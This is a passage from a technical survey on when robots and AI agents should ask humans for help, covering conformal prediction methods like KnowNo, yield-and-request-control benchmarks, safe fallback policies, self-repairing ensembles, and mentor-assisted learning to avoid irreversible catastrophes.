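1. For each example, take the probability p that the model gave to the correct option and calculate the score 1 − p. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
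2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With N examples and an error target of ε, the cut-off is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the 18th smallest score is the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. In a new task, keep every option with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3. These options form the prediction set.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

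If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.03, the first two remain and the robot asks which one the person meant. If the probabilities are 0.75, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, only the first remains and the robot acts.

The guarantee assumes that the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples. The correct option in the new task also has a score, still unknown, which makes 20 scores in total. Nothing distinguishes the new task from the others, so when the scores are ranked, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions. In 18 of them it doesn't exceed the cut-off, so the prediction set contains the correct option with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%.

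This argument doesn't depend on how good the language model is. A worse model gives correct options lower probabilities, which raises the cut-off and lets more options into the set. The robot then makes up for the weaker model by asking for help more often.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 examples that the designer might have drawn. If the examples are unusually easy, the cut-off ends up too low. With 19 examples, there is about an 8% chance that the true rate is below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and aimed above the target, to have a 99% chance of meeting it. For a target of 85%, this means aiming for about 89%. Labelling the examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

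### Several steps in a row

A robot that is right 90% of the time at each of three steps completes only about 73% of its tasks, if the errors are independent. Its earlier actions also affect the situations it faces later, so the steps are not the separate draws from one source that the counting argument requires.

KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one example and scores it by the step where the correct action had the lowest probability. If the correct actions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The robot applies the cut-off calculated from these scores at every step of a new task. If the correct action with the lowest probability meets the cut-off, all the others do too, so the guarantee covers the entire task. However, if many calibration tasks contain a difficult step, the cut-off loosens for easy steps as well, and the robot asks more questions there.

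*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to teams of robots. Each robot has its own prediction set, so a user can easily tell which robot needs help.

### Results from 2023

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about an object, a number or a position. The target success rate was 85%, and KnowNo came closer to it overall than any other method. How often the robot asked for help depended heavily on how the instructions were phrased. It asked in 18% of the tasks with a vaguely described object, 69% with a vague position and 79% with a vague number.

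Ren and colleagues also tested two real robots. One sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. The other worked in an office kitchen, where it fetched drinks, put things in drawers and threw things away. The researchers mainly compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability exceeds a chosen level. They adjusted that level until Simple Set planned as accurately as KnowNo in simulation, so they could compare how often each asked for help.

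| Robot | Method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for the plan and asked 14 percentage points less often than Simple Set. The food-sorting robot still asked at least one question in 92% of its trials. Help almost doubled the share of tasks it completed, but someone had to be available nearly every time.

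The kitchen robot chose a correct plan for 87% of its tasks but completed only 76%, because it carried out correct plans successfully about 86% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses, so it applied to the planning rate, not the completion rate.

These experiments used PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E regardless of their content. With that model, KnowNo still met the 85% target for its plans, but it asked for help in 86% of the kitchen tasks.

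### Fewer needless questions

A robot that asked about every task would meet any target error rate as long as its helper was reliable, so later researchers looked at whether the questions were necessary. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the language model a library of worked examples that explain why certain options are valid. For each new task, the model receives the three most similar examples and reasons about its own options before it chooses.

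The table shows their results on 200 kitchen tasks that emphasize safety. All three methods used GPT-4 Turbo, and the two conformal ones had a target success rate of 85%. Success here means that the options the robot was considering included what the user wanted.

| | Success | Asked for help | Asked although the task was clear | Wrong or over-confident when certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
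| Worked examples with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Worked examples alone | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo asked for help in about half of the tasks where it didn't need any, which is excessive. Better reasoning removed most of these unnecessary questions without lowering the success rate. The version without conformal prediction did even better, but a designer can't set its success rate in advance and can only measure it afterwards.

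Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested KnowNo independently in *AmbiK*. They ran it with GPT-3.5 on its original kitchen tasks and found a success rate of 79% and a help rate of 80%, which they consider consistent with the 2023 results. They then wrote 1,000 harder tasks, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. For example, when there are several mugs, the robot is told to pour coffee into either "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug". In the second case, it should ask which mug the person wants. But it should not ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad.

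KnowNo and two other conformal methods did badly on these tasks. The robot typically either always asked or never asked, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. In most cases, simply prompting the model to label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" produced more accurate predictions. The newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so a current model might do better. The result still shows a weakness, because conformal prediction controls how often the set contains the right option, but when the robot asks depends on the quality of the model's probabilities.

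In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to improve those probabilities by taking the cut-off into account when training the language model. The training penalises a wrong option that clears the cut-off, but only when the correct option clears it too. The model therefore learns to find the right answer before it learns to rule out the wrong ones. In a simulated grid world, this led to a lower help rate than other training methods.

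### An average over all tasks

A target of 85% can easily mislead an operator about how reliable the robot is when it acts alone. In Liang and colleagues' test, KnowNo almost exactly met its target across all tasks, but when it was certain and did not ask, its choice was wrong or over-confident 35.3% of the time. The overall success rate was much higher because it included the many tasks in which a person made the final choice.

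The average can also hide a situation in which the robot regularly fails. In one task Ren and colleagues describe, a person told the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there was a top drawer and a middle one. Only the top drawer cleared the cut-off, so the robot didn't ask. The person meant the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success. But the researchers set up such tasks so that the person was equally likely to mean either drawer. The language model receives the same text in both cases and is biased towards the top drawer, so with these options the robot would be wrong half the time.

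This is a blind spot, like the ambulance that looks like a white car. It occurred even though the calibration tasks included vague instructions about drawers. The robot still met its overall target because it did well enough on other tasks.

A situation missing from the calibration tasks can be worse. Suppose one bowl in 500 has a metallic glaze, and the robot's camera system labels it as plastic. Given the label "plastic bowl", the language model assigns the microwave a probability of 0.97, which leaves no second option to ask about. A set of 400 randomly chosen calibration tasks has a 45% chance of including no such bowl. If the robot gets all of these bowl tasks wrong, its overall failure rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. The robot can therefore meet a 90% success target and still start a fire every time it handles a bowl with this glaze.

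More calibration examples would not help much, because a few glazed bowls among thousands of tasks would hardly move the cut-off, and a slightly higher cut-off would still exclude an option with a probability of 0.03. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the text to describe everything in the surroundings that matters.

A designer could calculate a separate cut-off for each kind of situation, so that the error target holds within each kind and not just overall. With a target of 10%, this takes at least nine examples of each kind. With only eight, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so every option stays in the set and the robot always asks. Asking is sensible when there are no examples of a kind of situation, but the robot has to recognise that the kind is new, and it can't tell a glazed bowl from a plastic one.

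A blind-spot predictor could help here if it had learned from earlier accidents that, for example, shiny white bowls often cause problems. It could then make the robot ask for help even when only one option clears the cut-off.

### Allowing for distribution shift

The counting argument also fails if conditions change after calibration. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the guarantees "collapse" once the distribution shifts. Researchers have responded with two kinds of methods.

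Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how large the shift can be and raises the cut-off to allow for it. Suppose at most 5% of the tasks in use are of a kind missing from calibration, and the robot might fail all of them. Calibrating for 95% instead of 90% is enough to keep the overall success rate at 90%, because 0.95 × 0.95 is just over 0.90. With 19 examples, the cut-off moves from the 18th smallest score to the largest. If up to 10% of tasks could be new, the robot would have to be right on all the familiar ones, so it would always have to ask.

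*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies this idea to predictions about a robot arm's movements. Rahaman and colleagues combine the idea with diffusion models, which generate artificial data, and report that their planner stayed safe under various shifts in a simulator. Someone still has to decide how large a shift to allow for. The calculation also allows the robot to fail on every new task, as long as such tasks are few.

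Online methods adjust the cut-off while the robot works. In a simple version, the software updates it after every task:

new cut-off = old cut-off + η(e − ε).

Here e is 1 if the correct option was missing from the prediction set and 0 otherwise, ε is the error target and η sets the size of the adjustment. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.745, so an option with a probability of 0.27 now stays in the set. Each task without a miss lowers the cut-off by 0.005. Nine such tasks cancel one miss, so the long-run share of misses is near 10%, even if the environment keeps changing.

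*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) applies online methods to robot control, using a cut-off that rises as the distribution shifts. A robot's data resemble a time series because lighting, surfaces and other conditions change over time. These changes violate the standard method's assumption but not the online version's.

Online adjustment has three drawbacks for an agent that asks for help. The software has to find out afterwards whether the correct option was missing, which is easy if the person notices the wrong mug but hard if nobody is watching. The cut-off also rises only after a mistake, which is acceptable for mugs but not for bowls if the mistake could start a fire. Finally, the long-run rate is still an average, so a rare situation can go wrong every time.

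### Calibrating what the robot does

KnowNo calibrates the choice of a plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. More recent systems also account for the robot's movements. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot generates several possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A model describes these outcomes in words, and a vision-language model chooses the one that fits the instruction or answers "none of the above". As in KnowNo, conformal prediction then turns the vision-language model's probabilities into a set of answers.

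If the set contains one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot can't do the task and clarifying the instruction wouldn't help, so it asks for a handover and learns from the person's corrections. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods that choose movements without calibration.

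Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate the threshold at which a robot arm asks for help, based on whether it completes the whole task. A predictor estimates how far the arm's next movement would differ from an expert's, and the arm asks the expert when this estimate exceeds the threshold. The researchers test each candidate threshold by running complete tasks and counting the failures. A threshold passes if so few failures would be very unlikely were the true failure rate at the allowed limit. They then choose the passing threshold with the fewest requests for help.

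The test is demanding. Suppose the limit is 20% failures, ten candidate thresholds are each tested on 100 tasks, and the designer accepts a 5% risk of approving any bad threshold. Splitting that risk across the ten candidates means testing each at the 0.5% level, so a candidate passes only if it fails at most nine of its 100 tasks. Calibration therefore takes 1,000 runs, which use only computing time in a simulator but would break many dishes in a real kitchen.

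Liu and colleagues tested three robot models on four groups of tasks in a simulator. The arm met its target in 11 of the 12 combinations and missed the other by 1.1 percentage points. The targets were modest, between 35% and 80%. With the π0-FAST model, the average success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0% while the arm asked at 49% of steps. Asking equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time.

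The arm also stores the expert's corrections and uses them later. Over several rounds, it succeeded more often and asked for help less often. But each added correction changes how the arm behaves, so the old threshold no longer carries a guarantee, and the researchers recalibrated with new tasks every time.

*INSIGHT* (2025), another system for robots of this type, relies less on conformal prediction. It uses the model's uncertainty over a series of movements to learn when to call for help. *INSIGHT* concludes that conformal prediction is a useful baseline, but robots that act over time need methods designed for them.

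In Liu and colleagues' tests, the expert was another trained policy. KnowNo's guarantee likewise assumes a person who always picks the right option when it is available. If a robot asks for help in 67% of its tasks and the person chooses wrongly in 5% of those, the overall failure rate rises by up to about 3 percentage points. The calibration would have to include these mistakes for the target to hold.

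A robot can instead consider a person's skill when deciding whether to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a mobile robot on records of how much past interventions had helped, so that it calls someone when they are likely to improve the outcome. They tested it in simulation with users of different skill levels and then with real people. The robot explored more efficiently, sent fewer unnecessary alerts, and supported novices better without making experts perform worse.

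## Yielding control to an expert not met in training

Most of the systems so far used a record of help or mistakes to learn when to ask, such as an oracle's corrections in Catcher or a driver's demonstrations on the highway. A robot on its first day in an unfamiliar building has no such record. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study an agent that has never worked with its expert. The agent has never needed an expert, because it trained only on tasks it can master alone.

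At test time the tasks change and an expert becomes available. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the agent, called the novice, or the expert controls the robot or game character. The policy can use the current observation and the novice's internal calculations, but not the expert's, because the expert may be a person or a company's closed model. The researchers call this problem Yield and Request Control (YRC). *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, uses the name YRC-0 for the case in which the agent has no contact with the expert during training.

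### Taking control back

Many earlier systems only decide when to call for help. A coordination policy decides at every step whether the expert should have control, so it also decides when the handover ends.

Suppose the novice yields whenever its most likely action has a probability below 0.6. When its robot arm reaches an oddly shaped block, that probability drops to 0.4 and the expert takes over. Once the expert has a firm grip on the block, the probability rises to 0.8 and the novice takes back control. The expert acts for only a few steps and doesn't have to judge when the novice is ready.

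The same rule can end a handover too early. A car that can't tell an ambulance from a white car is equally confident beside both, so it would take control back while the expert was still pulling over. As with the comparison of p_a and p_h, small fluctuations can also make control switch back and forth.

### A score for any price of help

The score for a step in which the expert acts is

r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α × R̄.

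R(s_t, a_t) is the reward from the environment. R̄ is the average reward per step that the expert earns when doing the whole test task alone, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty for using the expert. There is no penalty when the novice acts. At α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero.

In an invented example, the expert earns 10 points over 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2, and the novice earns 4 points alone. A mixed policy that uses the expert for 20 of the 50 steps earns 8 points before the penalty for using the expert and 8 − 4α after it.

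| Price α | Always expert | Mixed policy | Always novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Area under the curve | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A test would favour always using the expert if the penalty for doing so, α, were 0.25, but the mixed policy if it were 0.5. Danesh and colleagues expect this penalty to vary widely between users, so they measure the average score at several values of α and calculate the area under the resulting curve, which is largest for the mixed policy.

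The area gives every price equal weight, so it is a summary for people who don't yet know what their expert will cost. In this example, a company whose experts cost very little, say α = 0.1, should still use the expert all the time, because that scores 9 and the mixed policy scores 7.6.

The formula penalizes each step under the expert's control but not the switch itself, so 20 handovers of one step each carry the same penalty as one handover of 20 steps. A human driver needs seconds to take over each time, so the 20 short handovers would be far more demanding and probably impossible. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the real burden varies with time and circumstances.

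### A rehearsal with a weakened agent

A coordination policy needs settings, such as the confidence below which the novice yields control. A designer would normally try several values with the real expert on realistic tasks and keep the best. Here the designer has neither the expert nor the tasks, so Danesh and colleagues test the settings with substitutes.

| Role | In the test | In the rehearsal |
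|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New tasks | Training tasks |
| Expert | An expert at the new tasks | The trained agent |
| Novice | The trained agent | A deliberately weakened agent |

The trained agent can serve as the expert because it has mastered the training tasks. The researchers produced a weak partner for it by cutting the training short. In the grid worlds and video games, the weak agent received half the usual training. In the robot tasks, it learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100.

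Ideally, the weakened agent would score as low on the training tasks as the trained agent does on new ones. If the trained agent scores 9 on the training tasks and 3 on new ones, the weakened agent should score 3 on the training tasks. The researchers couldn't match the scores this closely in every environment, so they accepted a weakened agent if its score on the training tasks was at most half the trained agent's score on those tasks and at most five times the trained agent's score on new ones. In this example, any score up to 4.5 would pass.

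The rehearsal therefore requires an estimate of how badly the agent will do after the change, which a designer may not have. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable stand-in, and they found that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of those. Their results show how well it works when the stand-in is reasonably close.

A more basic difference is that the weakened agent fails from too little practice, so it may hesitate between actions. A fully trained agent in a new situation may be wrong without hesitating, and a confidence threshold that worked for the weakened agent could miss these errors.

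### 23 methods in 19 environments

The February 2025 study covers three grid worlds from MiniGrid, 11 video games from Procgen and five robot-arm tasks from CLIPort. The new tasks use larger grids, a harder version of each game, or objects with unfamiliar shapes and colours. The experts are policies trained on the new tasks or, for the robot arm, scripts with access to the solution.

Danesh and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,600 coordination policies from 23 methods, which fall into five groups.

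| Group | Methods | When the expert acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 3 | Always, never, or on a coin toss at each step |
| Random asking | 1 | With a probability chosen in the rehearsal |
| Confidence thresholds | 5 | When the novice's confidence falls below a cut-off |
| Novelty detection | 7 | When the input looks unlike the training data |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | When a network trained with the real expert on the new tasks chooses it |

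The five confidence methods all start from the numbers the novice calculates for its possible actions. One uses the highest probability, for example, and another uses the gap between the two highest. The novelty detector, Deep SVDD, learns to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and treats anything that lands far from the centre as new. Deep SVDD and the reinforcement learner each have seven versions, one for every combination of inputs drawn from the raw observation, the novice's internal features and its action probabilities.

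The reinforcement learner's score is an estimate of the best achievable score. The learner does not solve the problem, because it trains under conditions excluded from the other methods' training.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Methods tuned in the rehearsal came first in 14, and fixed rules, which need no tuning, came first in the other five. Counting first places can exaggerate the differences between methods, since a tiny lead counts as much as a large one, but these counts still give a designer little reason to pick one method in advance.

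Surprisingly, asking for help at random beat more elaborate methods in several environments. One possible reason is that low confidence doesn't always mark the states where help is needed. Suppose a novice makes its serious errors at a confidence of 0.95, and its confidence falls to 0.5 when it chooses between equally good moves. If it asks for help whenever its confidence is below 0.7, the expert takes over only for the harmless choices and prevents none of the errors. Asking at random in 30% of steps would put the expert in control for about 30% of them. Well-timed requests did beat random ones in Liu and colleagues' tests, but their predictor had information about the expert.

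Confidence thresholds did significantly better than novelty detection in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly video games and robot tasks. A novelty detector can call the expert for harmless changes, such as the red trees beside the highway. The comparison covered only one novelty detector, with its default settings, so another might do better.

### Where the gap to the best score is largest

In three environments, the simple methods came close to the reinforcement learner. In DoorKey, where a character has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, a threshold on the novice's highest raw output matched it. In LavaGap, where a wrong step near the lava is fatal, a confidence threshold and a novelty detector both came close. In the climbing game Climber, the confidence methods were statistically indistinguishable from the reinforcement learner, although the novice had practised only on easy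 levels.

The robot arm was much harder. In all five tasks, even the weakest version of the reinforcement learner did better than every other method.

| Robot task | Lead of reinforcement learning over the other methods |
|---|---|
| Packing boxes with pairs of objects | 13.7% |
| Separating piles | At least 20.9% |
| Assembling kits | At least 30.7% |
| Putting blocks in bowls | At least 35.1% |
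| Stacking a pyramid | At least 40.3% |

In the box-packing task, the weakest reinforcement learner scored 0.83 and the best of the other methods 0.73.

To find the cause, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of the procedure at a time. Choosing settings with the real expert and the new tasks, instead of in the rehearsal, barely improved scores in most environments, with the games Bossfight and CoinRun as the two notable exceptions. Scores rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments when they kept the rehearsal but used it to choose among policies from the reinforcement learner. They conclude that the rehearsal is good enough and that a single cut-off on confidence or novelty is too simple a rule.

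The first conclusion is well supported for the environments they kept. The second is less certain because the replacement changed two things. The reinforcement learner can represent more complex rules, and it learned them from the real expert on the new tasks. Part of its lead may come from that experience, which no designer would have before deployment. Separating the two effects would require training an equally flexible network without access to the expert or the new tasks, which the researchers list as future work.

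In 15 of the 19 environments, the reinforcement learner did better with the raw observation than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to do a task alone doesn't develop easily readable signals of its own uncertainty. The raw observation helped less in the grid worlds, where it is simple and the novice's features already contain most of its information.

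### Asking after the coin has gone past

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024), shows what an agent's internal signals can miss. It used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right, so the agent can win by running right without learning what a coin is. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent runs past it.

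Asking a mentor improved performance with every method the researchers tried. But when the method was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked too late, after it had made its mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so a signal calculated from it can't react to a coin in the wrong place. The signal can only rise later, when something else about the situation becomes unusual.

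In CoinRun, late help is still useful because the mentor can walk the character back. Beside an ambulance or on a staircase, asking for help after the error may be useless. CoinRun's reward can therefore make an agent's requests look better timed than they are, so a test for a real robot should also record whether each request came before the first serious error.

A detector that uses the raw image at least has the coin in its input. It still has to learn that the coin's position matters and the background colour doesn't, and it can't learn this from the training levels.

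### A safe-driving policy as the expert

These methods assume that an expert will take over when the agent yields control. A robot left running for a week may have nobody nearby, and even an operator at the controls can't specify the movement of every joint many times a second. Several groups have therefore tried to replace the expert with software.

In an early example, *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) trained an agent to steer on a highway in the racing game Assetto Corsa. The agent saw only the screen. It first imitated about two hours of human driving, then improved by trial and error.

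To limit crashes during the second stage, the researchers used a person's labels to train a safety network that classified each image as safe or unsafe. When it classified an image as unsafe, a separate policy, already trained to drive safely, took over until the car was out of danger. The learning agent then regained control.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv report significantly fewer accidents, mainly early in the trial-and-error stage. Such a fallback works best then, because an untrained agent makes many mistakes that even a modestly skilled driver could prevent. The agent also learned faster, because it spent less time in situations that a good driver would never get into.

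The advantage shrinks after training. If the safety network has never learned to recognise an ambulance, the agent drives on. If the network does detect the ambulance, the safe policy still has to make the agent pull over. Unlike a human expert, who brings knowledge from outside the system, this fallback has only what its designers gave it in advance.

### Corrections that are learned after the first failure

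*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) measures how little a warning achieves by itself. The main test uses a simulated two-legged walker that controls its movements from camera images. Zhao makes the walker's torso three or five times as heavy, a change it never experienced in training.

Detecting the change was easy. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal situations caught more than 95% of the situations in every changed version tested, including versions with torso weights that Zhao had not used to set it. But an alarm doesn't specify which joint should move differently, or by how much.

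Zhao's system adds a small correction to the walker's usual action:

action = usual action + correction for this type of change.

A network turns recent camera frames into a list of numbers, and the system compares this list with the averages for normal conditions and for each known type of change. If the normal average is closest, the system adds no correction. Otherwise, it uses the correction network for the closest type of change, trained on pairs of better and worse attempts under that change. The original controller stays the same, so a bad correction can't damage what it already does well.

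The table shows the results for four changes to the walker. The return is the total reward from one attempt.

| Change | Return without correction | Effect of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Torso 3 times as heavy | 26.4 | +5.25 |
| Torso 5 times as heavy | 26.8 | +5.95 |
| Gravity 5 times as strong | 21.3 | +2.61 |
| Motor gearing cut to 0.3 of normal | 65.2 | −17.05 |

Only the two improvements with a heavy torso are statistically significant, and they are small. An increase in return from 26 to 32 leaves the walker performing almost as badly as before. By comparison, its return was about 976 with doubled damping, a change so mild that the system classified 99.6% of situations as normal.

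As with the classifiers in Catcher, a better test score did not bring better performance. The correction network for gearing correctly distinguished better actions from worse ones 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the heavy torso, yet performance appears to have fallen. Zhao attributes this to the walker's uneven results with weak gearing, where some attempts failed completely and others went fairly well. A "better" attempt therefore often reflected luck, and the network had no consistent mistake to correct.

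The alternatives lowered the return under normal conditions. Retraining the original controller on the changed conditions reduced it by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another, and applying a single correction everywhere reduced it by 410. With separate corrections, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Zhao's system therefore helps only from the second time a robot meets a change, because the robot must first collect rewards under that change to learn a correction. A person also has to define the types of change. Zhao tried eight methods for separating known changes from new ones, and all performed close to random guessing, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.67, so a robot that meets a new change would apply the correction for an old one. When the torso was only twice as heavy, the corrections learned for larger weights lowered the average return from 40 to 36, although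 the results varied too much to rule out chance.

### An ensemble that retrains itself

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller meant to let a robot recover without an expert, a reward or a list of known problems. The controller is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each propose an action. During training, each network receives a different random selection of the robot's sensor readings. If one sensor later goes wrong, the networks that don't use it still propose sensible actions.

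Each network also reports a variance, which is high when it is unsure. The system combines the proposals one after another and gives less weight to those with a high variance. If the combined proposal so far has mean μ̄ and variance σ̄², and the next network proposes μ with variance σ², then

k = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σ²) and new mean = μ̄ + k(μ − μ̄).

Suppose a healthy network outputs a joint movement of 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and a network with a faulty sensor outputs 1.0 with a variance of 0.09. Then k is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, and the combined action is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28, compared with 0.6 for a simple average.

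After each step, the system then trains every network towards the combined action, which it treats as the right answer. Networks that are less sure than the group get a larger weight. In the example, the faulty network has a weight of about 0.97 and the healthy one about 0.59, so the update mainly pulls the faulty network towards the healthy one.

Lemmel and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with three kinds of sensor trouble:

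- **A shifted sensor.** A constant error in one joint angle left a four-legged robot unable to walk. Ensembles whose networks saw 50% or 70% of the readings recovered to nearly their original performance. An ensemble whose networks saw everything did not recover.
- **A dead sensor.** When another joint angle was stuck at zero, the robot recovered only partly.
- **Growing noise.** A two-legged running robot travelled further before it collapsed than it did without the updates.

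Without updates, the ensembles did not recover after the sensor shift, no matter how many readings their networks received. The robot therefore needs both variety among its networks and continued training.

Recovery also takes time. The networks change after every step, but the four-legged robot regained its ability to walk over 100 episodes. A warehouse robot that falls over can perhaps wait that long, but a car with a faulty steering sensor would still need to stop safely before it could use the updates to recover.

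The method also depends on unreliable networks producing high variance estimates. A network that is wrong but has a low variance gets a large weight in the combined action and is corrected only slightly. If the feature that matters is missing from all the sensors, there is no reliable network for the others to learn from. Every network would drive past the ambulance, and the updates would reinforce the shared error. An ensemble can therefore restore behavior the agent learned in training, but it can't teach the agent about features the simulator left out.

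Lemmel and colleagues have not yet tested their software with several faulty sensors at once or on a physical robot. The software can also learn from an expert when one is present, by using the expert's action in place of the group's. In those experiments the expert was another trained policy, and the system compared the expert's action with the novice's at every step to decide which should act. A person could not supply an action at every step, so with a human expert the agent would again have to decide by itself when to ask.

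## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

A collision with a pedestrian cannot be undone, unlike a missed coin in CoinRun. The agent gets only one attempt, which a single error can end.

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on the assumption that no single mistake does much harm, or that the agent returns to the start after each attempt, so it can try every action and keep what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that trying every action is hopeless when some errors are irreparable, because an untried action could lead to a very good outcome or a disaster, and the agent could find out which only by trying it. They therefore give the agent a mentor who can demonstrate the right action.

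### Small risks add up

Suppose a car has a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per step would have to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

A low average risk is therefore not enough. Suppose a car's risk of catastrophe at each step is 1 divided by the square root of the total number of steps in its run. This risk tends to zero as runs get longer, but in a run of 10,000 steps it is still 1% per step, and the car has almost no chance of surviving them all. The calibrated robot planner had a similar weakness, because its error target was an average over tasks. Plaut and colleagues instead want the total chance of catastrophe over the whole run to come close to the mentor's.

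### The mentor and the product of payoffs

At each step t, the agent observes an input x_t, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It then either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor, whose policy π^m gives one action for every input. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the chance of getting through the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

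R_T = Π_t μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, y_t).

If the mentor would have a 99% chance of surviving and the agent has a 96% chance, the regret is 0.03. A regret close to 1 means the mentor would almost certainly survive and the agent almost certainly won't.

The agent never observes the payoffs, just as a driver finds out whether they crashed but not how likely a crash was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, and the number of queries must grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the query rate tends to zero as runs get longer.

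An agent in the real world hardly ever meets exactly the same input twice, so an answer about one input has to help with others. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization:

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x'))| ≤ L‖x − x'‖.

Here the agent faces input x but copies what the mentor did in x'. Its chance of survival at that step differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

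### Too few queries make catastrophe almost certain

According to the first theorem, if an algorithm's number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps T, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as T tends to infinity. So for any such algorithm and a long enough run, there is an environment where the mentor would be perfectly safe but the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. This holds even if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

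The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections and uses a coin toss for each section to decide which of two actions is safe, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is riskiest in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, which keeps the environment consistent with local generalization.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes about 450,000 wrong choices. None has a risk above 1 in 20,000, and the average risk is 1 in 40,000. But together they reduce the chance of survival to about e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

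The researchers have to choose the number of sections carefully. With a million sections, one for every step, each error would be so mild that an agent that was always wrong would still have at least a 61% chance of survival. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about every section. Because queries grow more slowly than steps, the researchers can always pick a number between the two, and the agent's chance of survival then tends to zero.

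### A mentor whose policy can be learned

Real mentors usually follow a pattern, unlike the mentor in this proof. For example, a driver might brake whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below a certain length. An agent that knows the form of this rule only has to learn the length.

The VC dimension measures how complicated a class of policies is. For two actions, it is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. The braking rules have a VC dimension of 1, because at any single gap some rule brakes and another drives on, but no rule brakes at a long gap and drives on at a shorter one. In the proof of the first theorem, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

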